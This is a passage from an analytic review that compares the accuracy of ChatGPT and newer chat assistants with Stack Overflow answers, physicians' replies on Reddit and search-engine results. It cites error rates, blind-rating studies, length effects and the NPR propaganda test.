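The 12 programmers were the only people in the study who judged the human and ChatGPT answers by the same standard. They rated correctness from 1 to 5, giving the accepted human answers an average of 4.41 and ChatGPT's 3.21. This is decent evidence that the human answers were better, but it covers only eight questions, and ChatGPT had done slightly worse than usual on them.

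Acceptance evidently doesn't guarantee an answer's quality. The asker alone decides which answer to accept, often soon after it arrives and with no duty to test it thoroughly. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) describes a test in which people read questions that had exactly two answers and chose the better one without seeing votes or acceptance marks. They chose the accepted answer 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The readers may have known less than the askers, who could try the answers on their own code, so the disagreements don't show that the askers chose badly.

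Accepted answers also come only from questions that ended well. Abdelaziz (2026), in *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It*, examined all 54,637 questions posted over ten years on a sister site for Ethereum blockchain developers. Between 2016 and 2025, the share of questions that received an answer fell from 88% to 69%, and the share with an accepted answer fell from about 52% to about 24%. The typical wait for a first answer grew from just over two hours to nearly 13.

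A question with no accepted answer may still have received a good one, since new users in particular may not bother to accept an answer. Askers with very low reputation scores accepted an answer to about 20% of their questions, compared with about 67% for those with the highest scores. Still, someone who posts a question can't count on getting the kind of answer Kabir and colleagues used for comparison. ChatGPT always produced an answer within seconds, but that is an advantage only if its answers are right often enough.

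### Faulty code in the forum's own answers

Researchers had been finding mistakes on Stack Overflow long before ChatGPT, among them Tianyi Zhang, who later worked on the Purdue study. In *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, Zhang, Upadhyaya and Reinhardt (2018) looked for code that misused library functions in ways that could cause crashes or waste a computer's resources, typically by calling functions in the wrong order or leaving out a check that should come first. They compared the site's examples with patterns common in GitHub projects and found possible misuse in 31% of posts, a rate that *Analyzing and Supporting Adaptation of Online Code Examples* (2019) repeats. Accepted and upvoted posts were not necessarily more reliable than the rest.

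The 31% probably overstates the rate of wrong answers, because a departure from the usual pattern isn't always a mistake and short examples often omit checks to keep the main point clear. But it covers only one kind of fault, while Kabir and colleagues counted any wrong sentence.

Security has been studied the most, and the rates of insecure code are high. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer and colleagues trained a program to recognise insecure code and applied it to 3,834 security-related snippets. It classed 30% as insecure, according to the summary in *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024). Programmers had copied insecure snippets from the site into 196,403 Android apps.

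Chen and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, collected security code that appeared on Stack Overflow more than once, in identical or similar form. Of these snippets, 1,802 were secure and 1,319 (42%) were insecure. Insecure answers were common throughout the years they studied. *An Empirical Study of Developers' Discussions about Security Challenges* (2021) cites the 2019 study as finding almost 45% of security answers insecure.

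These rates apply to code for tasks such as encryption and password handling, where mistakes are easy to make and hard to see. The rate is much lower for ordinary code. Rahman and colleagues, whose work the 2024 encryption paper also summarises, searched 529,054 blocks of Python code from 44,966 answers for six insecure practices. They found that 3,685 blocks (0.7%) contained at least one. Even if each of those blocks came from a different answer, at most about 8% of the answers would be affected.

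A small number of bad examples can still spread widely. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (2019) traced 99 vulnerable snippets to 2,859 projects on GitHub. Outdated answers add to the problem, since users updated only about a fifth of the obsolete answers that Zhang and colleagues studied.

The rates also change as people edit old posts and add new ones, so an error rate for Stack Overflow should be dated, just as one for ChatGPT should. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six security studies on newer data from the site, and four gave significantly different results. In one of the four, vulnerable C and C++ snippets had become proportionally more common. The two studies whose results held up both concerned the misuse of encryption functions in Java.

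None of these percentages is directly comparable to the 52%, but they show that some accepted answers contain errors, especially on security.

### The same check on both sides

Two smaller studies each used the same test to judge answers from the forum and from ChatGPT. In *Evaluating Privacy Questions From Stack Overflow*, Delile, Radel and colleagues (2023) took questions about software privacy, such as how an app should ask for permission to use personal data. They gave the same questions to the free, GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and removed the names from both sets of answers. Three annotators with privacy expertise then examined each pair.

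The two answers agreed on 56% of the 82 questions. Where they disagreed, the annotators found Stack Overflow's slightly more accurate. A later study, *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025), gives the resulting accuracy as 74% for Stack Overflow and 71% for ChatGPT, a difference of two or three questions.

The annotators judged whether the two answers agreed and, if not, which was more accurate, so the procedure would not have revealed a mistake that both shared. The researchers also dropped ten of their original 92 questions because nobody on Stack Overflow had answered them. This was unavoidable in a comparison of answers, but it removed the cases in which the forum had been no help.

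The second study, *Just another copy and paste?* (Hamer and colleagues, 2024), applied the same check for security vulnerabilities to Stack Overflow's code and to code that ChatGPT wrote for the same questions. It found 302 vulnerabilities in the forum's code and 248 in ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant. ChatGPT had slightly more snippets with at least one vulnerability, 87 against 83. The vulnerabilities were the same in only a quarter of snippets, so ChatGPT was not simply reproducing the forum's mistakes.

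In these studies, ChatGPT came much closer to the forum than you would expect from the 52%. But they covered only privacy and security, where Stack Overflow is weak. Hamer and colleagues also tested whether the code was safe without checking that it answered the question, and ChatGPT's most common problem in the Purdue study was misunderstanding the question. On ordinary programming questions in early 2023, the accepted answer was probably better than ChatGPT's, but nobody measured by how much.

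### Newer models on forum questions

Kabir and colleagues gave 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong to GPT-4, a newer model then available only to paying users. It answered six correctly. If it had corrected the same share of all GPT-3.5's wrong answers and made no new mistakes, the error rate would have fallen from 52% to about 37%. They did not test GPT-4 on questions that GPT-3.5 had got right, so its true error rate could have been higher.

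A much larger test followed at Prosus, the company that bought Stack Overflow in 2021. For *StackEval*, Shah, Genc and Araci (2024) assembled 925 questions posted between January 2018 and September 2023, mostly about programming, each with an accepted answer that had at least one upvote. A second set contained questions from September 2023 to May 2024, which were less likely to be in the models' training text. A language model compared each reply with the accepted answer and scored it from 0 to 3. A score of 2 or 3 counted as acceptable, meaning the asker could proceed without further help.

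| Model | Acceptable answers, older questions | Acceptable answers, recent questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 74.2% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.0% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% | 76.3% |
| o1-preview | 95.5% | 83.0% |

GPT-3.5's result on the older questions is close to the 53% that Kabir and colleagues found for questions from before ChatGPT's release. The standards differ, since here a reply could be acceptable with small inaccuracies, but the similar results suggest that the table can be read as a rough continuation of the Purdue study. Between GPT-3.5 and o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the share of unacceptable answers fell from 46% to less than 5% on older questions and from 78% to 17% on recent ones.

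The exact figures depend on the judge. Shah, Genc and Araci had human experts mark answers to 136 of the questions. The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo reasoning step by step with access to the accepted answer, agreed with the experts 84.4% of the time. A judge that was wrong about 16% of good answers and 16% of bad ones could not approve more than 84% of any model's answers. Since o1-preview got 95.5%, the judge must rarely have rejected good answers. Some of its mistakes may therefore have been approvals of bad ones, which would make the highest scores too high. But an error of that size could not account for the whole rise from 54% to 95%.

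Models may also have been trained on the questions used to test them. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Stack Overflow questions and concluded that much of their success probably came from having the questions and answers in their training data. The scores also depended on which model judged the answers. Claude's answers averaged 5.88 when Claude scored them and 7.21 when GPT-4o did.

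For someone who only wants an answer, whether the model memorized it or worked it out matters mainly when the question is about new software. The recent questions in the table are therefore the better guide, and all the models did worse on them.

Invented functions were a frequent fault in 2023. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) gave newer models both the older and the recent questions from Prosus and checked the code libraries the models recommended. Libraries that the researchers could not identify were rare in both sets. The study did not test whether the code worked.

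By late 2026, models were scoring close to the maximum on tests built from short, self-contained problems. *PerfArena* (2026) tested 13 models in seven programming languages on 99 exercises from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. Eleven produced accepted solutions at least 90% of the time at every level of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 100% on the easy and medium problems and 99% on the hard ones. These exercises state exactly what the program must do, so they don't test what GPT-3.5 most often failed at, which was working out what a confused person meant.

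The 52% figure is therefore out of date for current chat assistants. It is hard to say by how much, because nobody seems to have repeated the Purdue study's marking, done by hand for each sentence, with a 2026 model. The Prosus results suggest that most errors on familiar questions had disappeared by the end of 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since.

The harder questions now concern a programmer's own project. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow questions are mostly about a programming language in general and seldom require deep reasoning about a particular program. In *SWE-QA* (2025), human raters scored answers about the code of specific projects without knowing which method had produced them. Without seeing the project's code, GPT-5.1 averaged 8.75 out of 20 for correctness and 18.12 for clarity. Its scores improved substantially when it could retrieve the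 relevant code first.

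## Blind ratings of chatbot and human answers

Two studies from early 2023 seemed to contradict ChatGPT's critics. In both, people compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones without knowing which were which, and preferred ChatGPT's more than half the time.

Unlike Surge AI's raters, blind raters judge only the text, unless the writing reveals whether a chatbot or a person wrote it. But their ratings reflect accuracy only as far as they know the subject or look things up.

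### The HC3 collection

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, compiled the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus (HC3), which pairs human and ChatGPT answers to 24,322 questions in English and 12,853 in Chinese. The researchers couldn't afford to commission answers from experts, so they took the human answers from existing datasets and online encyclopedias. About 70% of the English questions come from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers added that phrase when they asked ChatGPT these questions.

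Eight volunteers then compared pairs of answers to about 30 questions from each part of the collection. They imagined they had asked the question and chose the more helpful answer. Overall, they chose ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese. The table gives results for the main fields, with the average number of words per answer in the whole collection.

| Questions | ChatGPT more helpful | Human length | ChatGPT length |
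|---|---|---|---|
| English: simple explanations | 59% | 134 | 195 |
| English: general facts | 72% | 35 | 132 |
| English: computer science concepts | 71% | 229 | 208 |
| English: finance | 60% | 202 | 226 |
| English: medicine | 23% | 93 | 210 |
| Chinese: finance | 75% | 81 | 121 |
| Chinese: psychology | 67% | 255 | 165 |
| Chinese: law | 56% | 29 | 144 |
| Chinese: medicine | 30% | 92 | 165 |

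If raters had chosen at random on 30 questions, ChatGPT would have won between 32% and 68% of the time in about 19 of 20 such tests, so several of these results could be luck. ChatGPT's losses in medicine fall outside that range in both languages. Guo and colleagues suggest that people giving medical advice came straight to the point, while ChatGPT was long-winded.

The eight volunteers, whom the paper calls experts, were frequent ChatGPT users, not specialists in law or medicine. ChatGPT sometimes invented legal provisions, and a reader without legal training could easily find such an answer helpful.

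The same eight volunteers, when shown a pair of answers, could also pick out ChatGPT's 90% of the time in English and 93% in Chinese. Nine other volunteers, who had never heard of ChatGPT, judged single answers and did about as well as chance, at 48% in English and 54% in Chinese. The helpfulness ratings came only from the first group, who could usually recognise ChatGPT's style.

### Doctors on Reddit

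The better-known study used raters who did know the subject. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check their credentials. A verified physician had answered each question in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The researchers asked ChatGPT the same questions that December and removed giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" from its replies. Three members of a team of health professionals then judged each pair of answers.

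| | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Quality of information, from 1 to 5 | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Less than acceptable quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Empathy, from 1 to 5 | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Average length in words | 211 | 52 |

These differences are large, but none of the rows measures accuracy. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that the raters considered accuracy only as one part of quality and did not check separately for false or invented statements. A reply could therefore score well by being thorough and clear.

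In two of the six examples in the paper, most raters preferred the reply that scored lower for quality of information. In one, someone who had run into a metal bar asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed warning signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The physician's reply scored 4.67 for quality and ChatGPT's scored 4.33, but all three raters preferred ChatGPT's, which scored twice as high for empathy. In the other, a question about a lingering cough, ChatGPT scored slightly higher for both quality and empathy, but two of the three raters preferred the physician, who suggested that it might be mild asthma and that an inhaler could help.

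### Longer replies

When the study came out, several academics raised the length of the answers as an issue in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*. Mirella Lapata, who works on language processing at the University of Edinburgh, said that without controlling for length, nobody could know whether the raters had judged style or content.

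Ayers and colleagues had partly anticipated this. The preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4% when they looked only at the longer half of the physicians' replies, and to 62.0% for the longest quarter. James Davenport, a professor of information technology at the University of Bath, concluded that ChatGPT might not win if the replies were equally long. These figures aren't enough to tell whether he is right, because even the longest quarter included replies as short as 62 words, and most of the replies in it were probably still much shorter than ChatGPT's.

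Length can raise ratings without raising accuracy because readers notice a missing point more easily than a false one. If each statement in a reply independently has a 95% chance of being right, a reply with 3 statements is entirely correct 86% of the time (0.95³), and one with 12 statements only 54% of the time (0.95¹²). The longer reply is still more likely to cover what the reader wanted. Kabir and colleagues failed an answer for a single wrong sentence, which penalised length, whereas raters voting for the answer they prefer tend to favour longer replies unless they spot the error.

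Some of the extra length was useful. When someone had splashed bleach in an eye, the physician said to flush it and gave the number for poison control, while ChatGPT explained how to flush the eye and said to continue for at least 15 minutes. But longer answers didn't always win in HC3. ChatGPT's answers lost in medicine, where they were about twice as long as the human ones, and won on computer science concepts, where they were slightly shorter.

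Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, tried to remove the difference in length between chatbot and physician answers. They took 200 cancer questions from r/AskDocs and told three chatbots to keep to the physicians' average of 125 words. Cancer specialists rated the replies blind from 1 to 5 and scored medical accuracy separately.

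| | Physicians | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 3.16 | 3.31 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Completeness | 2.89 | 3.21 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Empathy | 2.43 | 3.17 | 3.28 | 3.62 |
| Average length in words | 125 | 136 | 140 | 198 |

GPT-3.5, the model Ayers and colleagues had tested, scored 0.15 points higher than the physicians on accuracy, a gap that could be due to chance, and 0.74 points higher on empathy. GPT-4's lead on accuracy was too large to be due to chance, but less than half its lead on empathy. Claude's answers didn't keep to the word limit, so its scores are less informative.

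The control was also imperfect for the other two, because the physicians' replies varied much more in length, so many pairs still had one reply far longer than the other even though the averages matched. A stricter method is to compare only answers of similar length, as *RPC-Bench* (2026) does when people judge models' answers about research papers. In *MeditronFO* (2026), an AI judge compared medical versions of several language models with the models they were built from. One medical version won 75.3% of all comparisons but only 59.5% of those in which the two answers were within 20% of each other in length. Another version's win rate fell only from 89.1% to 85.8%.

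### Tone and the author's name

Davenport also doubted that the rating was blind in practice, since length and style "surely made it obvious" which reply was ChatGPT's. If so, the raters' opinions of AI could have affected their scores. All the raters had also coauthored the study.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, tested both points on 65 of the original questions. They recruited 1,454 members of the public online. Each read one question with one reply, and the researchers told them, truthfully or not, that a physician or a chatbot had written it. These are average ratings from 1 to 5:

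| Actual author | What readers were told | Empathy | Quality | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Physician | 3.65 | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| ChatGPT | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 3.10 | 2.76 |

Readers rated ChatGPT's replies higher whoever they thought had written them, so the original result did not depend on the coauthors. Every rating was higher when readers believed a physician had written the reply. If the clinicians in the first study recognised ChatGPT's style and reacted as these readers did, they would have given it lower scores, though clinicians may react differently.

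Ruben and colleagues also had research assistants, who did not know a chatbot was involved, score the wording of the replies on a scale from 1 to 3. The physicians' replies averaged 2.42 for seeming rushed, against 1.11 for ChatGPT's. ChatGPT acknowledged the patient's feelings more often and set out steps more clearly. Such wording doesn't make a medical statement true, but readers who probably couldn't check the medicine still trusted ChatGPT's replies more and rated the quality of their information higher.

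In *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (2025), a clinical psychologist gave 100 AI replies an average of 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but found their sympathy formulaic and often detached from what the person had written.

### Volunteers and paid specialists

Critics of the Reddit study also objected that forum volunteers are a weak comparison group. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute said that clinicians might answer very differently in a real care setting, where they know the patient. Davenport noted that the doctors were writing in public and, in the published examples, made no attempt at empathy. Nello Cristianini, who studies AI at the University of Bath, said the comparison was fair for the situation it covered, since both sides had only the text of the question, but added that working from text alone is natural for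 ChatGPT and not for a doctor.

A forum volunteer is the right comparison for someone choosing between ChatGPT and a forum. But *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), a study at Hannover Medical School in Germany, suggests that the result does not extend to doctors in general. It used 70 questions that hospital staff had sent to the school's drug information centre in 2023. Physicians and pharmacists at the centre draft each reply and a senior physician approves it, which the researchers estimate takes 30 to 120 minutes. GPT-3.5 answered the same questions.

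Three doctors compared the replies and preferred the centre's 97% to 100% of the time, even though ChatGPT's were typically more than twice as long. They found factual errors in 33% to 56% of ChatGPT's replies and 6% to 17% of the centre's, depending on the doctor. For example, ChatGPT described the antibiotic tazobactam as a sedative and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller.

Besides using a different comparator, this study differed from the Reddit study in its questions, which were in German, came from professionals and nearly always concerned a particular patient. The doctors also recognised ChatGPT's replies at least 99% of the time, so distrust of AI may have widened the gap. They often disagreed about which replies contained errors, but each of them found at least three times as many faulty replies from ChatGPT.

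*Can the current trends of AI handle a full course of mathematics?* (2025) reports a small comparison outside medicine. Mathematics teachers and an AI answered 16 questions that the teachers' own students had asked. People who saw the answers without labels preferred the teachers' on 12 questions and the AI's on one. The survey recorded only preferences, but it too suggests that ChatGPT's success on Reddit was partly due to hurried human replies.

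Blinding worked better in a study of eye care. *Comparison of Ophthalmologist and Large Language Model Chatbot Responses* (Bernstein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used 200 questions from a forum where volunteer ophthalmologists reply. The researchers told ChatGPT to write like a human and to refer patients to an ophthalmologist when it wasn't highly confident. Eight ophthalmologists then judged the answers one at a time and guessed the author correctly only 61% of the time.

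The specialist reviewers marked 22.6% of ChatGPT's answers and 24.6% of the human ones as containing something incorrect or inappropriate, a difference that could easily be chance. ChatGPT's errors included telling a patient that removing a cataract can make the eye smaller. The patient's eye may have looked smaller because surgery can cause the eyelid to droop. On this measure, GPT-3.5 did about as well as the volunteer specialists, which is a good result for a free program but a weaker one than the 78.6% preference in the Reddit comparison would suggest.

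### Newer models on the same forum

All the ChatGPT results above come from outdated models. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, by Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), is the most recent comparison with r/AskDocs. They collected 50 questions in June 2025, along with the most upvoted reply to each from a user tagged as a physician, and put the same questions to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four doctors rated every reply in ten categories, including accuracy and safety.

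In more than 90% of the ratings for each model, raters agreed that the reply was accurate. The physicians' replies scored significantly lower on accuracy and every other category except citing sources. This is the best evidence so far that chat assistants are now better than the forum on accuracy as well as tone.

The study has weaknesses, though. The doctors didn't know which model had written a reply, but the study doesn't mention hiding which replies came from people. The researchers designed the scoring guide for AI output and say they did not intend the Reddit replies as a benchmark of physicians' performance. A high accuracy score required a reply to show a clear grasp of the clinical concepts, which is hard to do in two sentences. *LEXam* (2025), a test built from law exams, had the same problem. It doesn't directly compare students' and models' written answers, partly because students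 write briefly under time pressure and the marking instructions suited models' answers better.

### From preference to reliability

A preference rate carries some information about accuracy. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared pairs of AI answers alongside the relevant source material. They saw no difference in 39 of 96 comparisons. In 41 of the other 57 (72%), they chose the answer that an AI judge had scored as more correct. With so few comparisons, the true figure could be anywhere from 59% to 82%.

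Raters who are right that often can still produce a misleading total if their mistakes favor one side. Suppose ChatGPT gives the more accurate reply to 50 of 100 questions and a physician to the other 50. The raters like ChatGPT's thorough, friendly style, so they choose its reply for 45 of the first 50 questions and 30 of the second 50. ChatGPT wins 75% of the votes, although it gave the more accurate reply to only half the questions.

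Preference ratings are a reasonable guide to which reply people would rather receive. That has some practical value, since a patient may ignore correct advice that is curt or hard to follow. But the ratings don't measure how often answers are wrong, because the preferred reply may be only the better of two wrong ones. They also count every question equally, however serious the mistake. If ChatGPT gave dangerous advice on 5 questions in 100, and raters caught all five but preferred its answers on the other 95, its preference rate would still be 95%.

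## The same questions put to chatbots and search engines

To compare how often chat assistants and search engines are wrong, researchers need to ask both the same questions with known answers. They also have to decide which part of a results page counts as the search engine's answer, and their findings depend heavily on that choice.

### Dementia questions in 2023

In March 2023, Hristidis, Ruggiano and colleagues put 60 questions to ChatGPT and Google for their paper *ChatGPT vs Google for Queries Related to Dementia and Other Cognitive Decline* (2023). Half came from a standard test of knowledge about Alzheimer's disease, which has 30 statements that people mark true or false. The researchers turned these into questions, such as whether high blood pressure may increase the risk of the disease. The other half asked about services, such as how to find adult day care in Riverside, California,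 and what it costs.

For Google, the researchers counted only what a user would see without clicking. This was the answer box at the top of the page or, for the 20 questions without one, the title and short extract of the first result that wasn't an advertisement. Three health and social care professionals then rated the replies.

The raters found 58 of ChatGPT's 60 replies highly relevant. Google's total was lower, although the paper gives it as 36 in the text and 45 in a table. But Google always named a source, usually one the raters considered reputable, and 19 of its replies carried a date from the past five years. ChatGPT named no sources and almost never gave a date. When asked where its information came from, it nearly always replied that it used a wide range of sources.

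The raters also called all of ChatGPT's replies objective, but this means little. Google's replies lost marks when they came from a company that sold care, and ChatGPT could hardly lose marks that way because it never named its sources.

None of these ratings measures errors. The Alzheimer's statements had an answer key, so the researchers could have checked half of the replies for correctness, but they did not. Their findings on sources and dates no longer apply to many chat assistants, which now search the web and link to what they find. Hristidis and colleagues predicted this change and also expected search engines to emphasize direct answers more.

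Experts have since preferred chat assistants on other medical topics. *Comparing large language models and search engine responses to common orthodontic questions* (Ren and Sun, 2026) put 45 questions to five language models and three search engines in December 2024. The median quality score was 4.00 for the models and 3.50 for the search engines. Like the doctors' scores in the Reddit studies, these are general ratings, not percentages of correct answers.

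### Turning a page of links into yes or no

A larger study did count right answers. *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2025) used 150 yes-or-no questions, such as "Is dexamethasone a good treatment for croup?" The questions came from TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems, with 50 each from 2020, 2021 and 2022. All the 2020 questions concerned COVID-19. TREC's organisers based the reference answers on the medical consensus at the time.

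The researchers turned search results into answers in four steps:

1. They submitted each question to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and collected the top 20 pages.
2. A program split every page into passages and chose the one most relevant to the question.
3. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, read the passage and replied "yes", "no" or "no answer provided". Its instructions were to use only the passage.
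4. The researchers compared the result with the reference answer.

By this method, 50% to 70% of search results gave the right answer. Most of the others gave no clear answer. Among the pages that answered, 80% to 90% were right. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four engines, and pages near the bottom of the top 20 were about as accurate as those near the top.

The researchers then put the questions to seven language models without retrieval. The models answered about 80% correctly. However, they had to reply "yes" or "no", so random guessing would get half the questions right on average, while a web page that did not answer the question scored nothing.

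Suppose that of 100 search results, 65 are right, 10 are wrong and 25 give no answer, for a score of 65%. If the reader tossed a coin whenever a page gave no answer, the expected score would be 65% + 12.5% = 77.5%, close to the models' 80%. Much of the apparent gap could therefore come from the scoring.

Fernández-Pichel and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by simulating two readers who skipped pages without an answer. The "lazy" reader accepted the first yes-or-no answer, while the "diligent" reader collected three and took the majority. Both generally did worse than the language models, so the scoring alone does not explain the models' lead.

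The diligent reader went through four or five results on average and the lazy one fewer than two or just two, yet the diligent reader made no fewer wrong decisions. This is surprising. If each page were right 85% of the time and pages made their mistakes independently, a majority of three would be right 94% of the time:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

The likely explanation is that pages tend to be wrong on the same questions, so a second or third page often repeats the first one's mistake. Agreement among pages was therefore weaker evidence on these questions than it seemed, although defenders of search had argued that opening several results reveals disagreement.

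The simulated readers believed whatever they read, but real people can trust a hospital's website more than a supplement seller's. GPT-3 may also have misread some passages. Only experiments with people can show what searchers would have concluded.

### Questions that defeated both

Each set of 50 contained between one and three questions that every model got wrong. Search engines also did badly on these. For the 2022 set, 60% of the top ten results gave the right answer across all questions, but only 4% did on the ones every model missed. The figures were 53% and 6% for 2020, and 50% and 23% for 2021. There are too few of these questions to prove much, but the pattern makes sense because language models learn from much the same web that search engines index.

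Some of the models' errors were clearly medical, such as GPT-4's claim that evening primrose oil might reduce the symptoms of eczema, which contradicts the clinical evidence. Other errors are debatable. When asked "Can bleach prevent COVID-19?", models replied that nobody should swallow bleach. The reference answer was yes, because bleach disinfects surfaces. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues thought a person would be unlikely to misread the question that way, but a warning against drinking bleach seems a reasonable reply to someone who asks it without context.

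### How much the wording mattered

The researchers asked each question in three ways: on its own, after a sentence in which the user claimed to be a non-expert looking for medical advice online, and after a longer introduction written as if from a committee of scientists and doctors reviewing the best research. The table shows the share of correct answers on the 2022 questions for five of the seven models.

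| Model | Question alone | "Non-expert" | "Expert committee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 56% | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 76% | 48% | 68% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 76% | 80% | 90% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 86% | 88% |

Each question is worth two percentage points, so small differences aren't meaningful. But ChatGPT's score rose by 14 points when the prompt presented the question as coming from an imaginary committee, more than it would have gained from switching to GPT-4 and sending the question alone. Few patients would think to write such an introduction. Even with the expert wording, GPT-4 scored only 68% on the 2021 questions.

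A comparison of ChatGPT with Google is therefore partly a comparison of two ways of asking questions. Stronger models have since replaced all seven, so the 80% figure is probably too low for a current assistant. The newer models in the table also gave more consistent answers than the older ones, although Koopman and Zuccon found that wording still affected how readily models accepted psychological myths in 2025.

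### What retrieval added

Fernández-Pichel and colleagues also gave five of the models passages from Google's top five results and told them to weigh this evidence against what they had learned in training. On the COVID-19 questions from 2020, four of the five models did worse with the passages. On the other two sets, the models tended to improve, and the weakest model gained most. With the expert wording, GPT-3 got 36% of the 2021 questions right without the passages, which is worse than guessing, and more than 70% with them. Most of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

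The quality of the passages had a clearer effect. The models hardly ever failed when the researchers gave them three correct passages, but accuracy dropped sharply when all three were wrong, especially on the 2020 and 2021 questions. Retrieval therefore makes an assistant's accuracy depend on that of the search results, which can supply an answer the model never learned or lead it to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

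### Fresh propaganda in 2026

In July 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots on foreign propaganda, which changes faster than health advice and is covered in fewer texts. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the testers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true.

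In June, for example, Russia had shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. The leading question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. All six chatbots in the test pointed out that the premise was wrong.

The testers put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex. NPR then compared the results with NewsGuard's fact-checks. The counts in the table come from Abu-Fadel (2026), *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

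| Source | Replies or result pages | Left the falsehood unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six chatbots | 180 | 12 | 7% |
| Four search engines | 120 | 18 | 15% |

The standard was lenient to both chatbots and search engines. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. A page with one accurate article and several pieces of propaganda therefore passed, even though a reader who clicked on the wrong link would have been misled.

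A chatbot's reply counted as a complete failure only if it began wrongly, never analysed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the wrong conclusion. The chatbots clearly debunked the story about three-quarters of the time and failed completely 12 times, which leaves roughly 30 muddled replies. In one of these, Meta AI attributed a false report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report; a fake video had used its name. Meta AI did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

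The sign test used for Surge AI's results does not fit here, because the two sides had different numbers of replies. A similar calculation compares the failure rates directly, using the overall rate of 10% (30 failures in 300):

z = (0.150 − 0.067) / √(0.1 × 0.9 × (1/120 + 1/180)) ≈ 2.4

This passes the usual threshold of 1.96, but the formula treats all 300 results as independent. They are not, because each false story produced 8 search pages and 12 chatbot replies. Three difficult stories could account for all 18 search failures, and one could account for all 12 chatbot failures. The gap also depends on which search engines were tested. If Yandex had produced 8 of the 18 failures, for instance, the other three engines would have failed on 10 pages out of 90, or 11%, and the chatbots' lead would be about half as large.

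Google objected that such queries are rare and do not represent normal use, which is a good reason not to apply the 7% and 15% figures to everyday questions. But the test reproduced the situation of someone looking up a false story they have just seen, and in that situation the chatbots did at least as well as a page of links.

### AI summaries above the links

NPR also collected 62 AI summaries from the top of Google's, Bing's and DuckDuckGo's results. Most of the summaries debunked the false stories, but the chatbots did so more often. At least 10 of the 62 left falsehoods unchallenged, a higher rate than among the ordinary links.

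The average combines very different results. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the stories. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, and most of its summaries failed to debunk the story. DuckDuckGo's results fell between the two. Because no engine showed a summary for every question, the three were not tested on the same set of questions, and none was tested on quite the same set as the chatbots.

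A poor summary may do more harm than a poor link because it appears first and a reader may stop there. Some of the chatbots' muddled replies were still useful because they affirmed a false story but then warned about its source, which the summaries seldom did.

NPR's results will be hard to reproduce because, after NPR shared the failed queries, Bing stopped showing summaries for them and Google said it had updated some of its responses. These fixes help people who ask the same questions, but they show little about how the search engines would handle a new false story.

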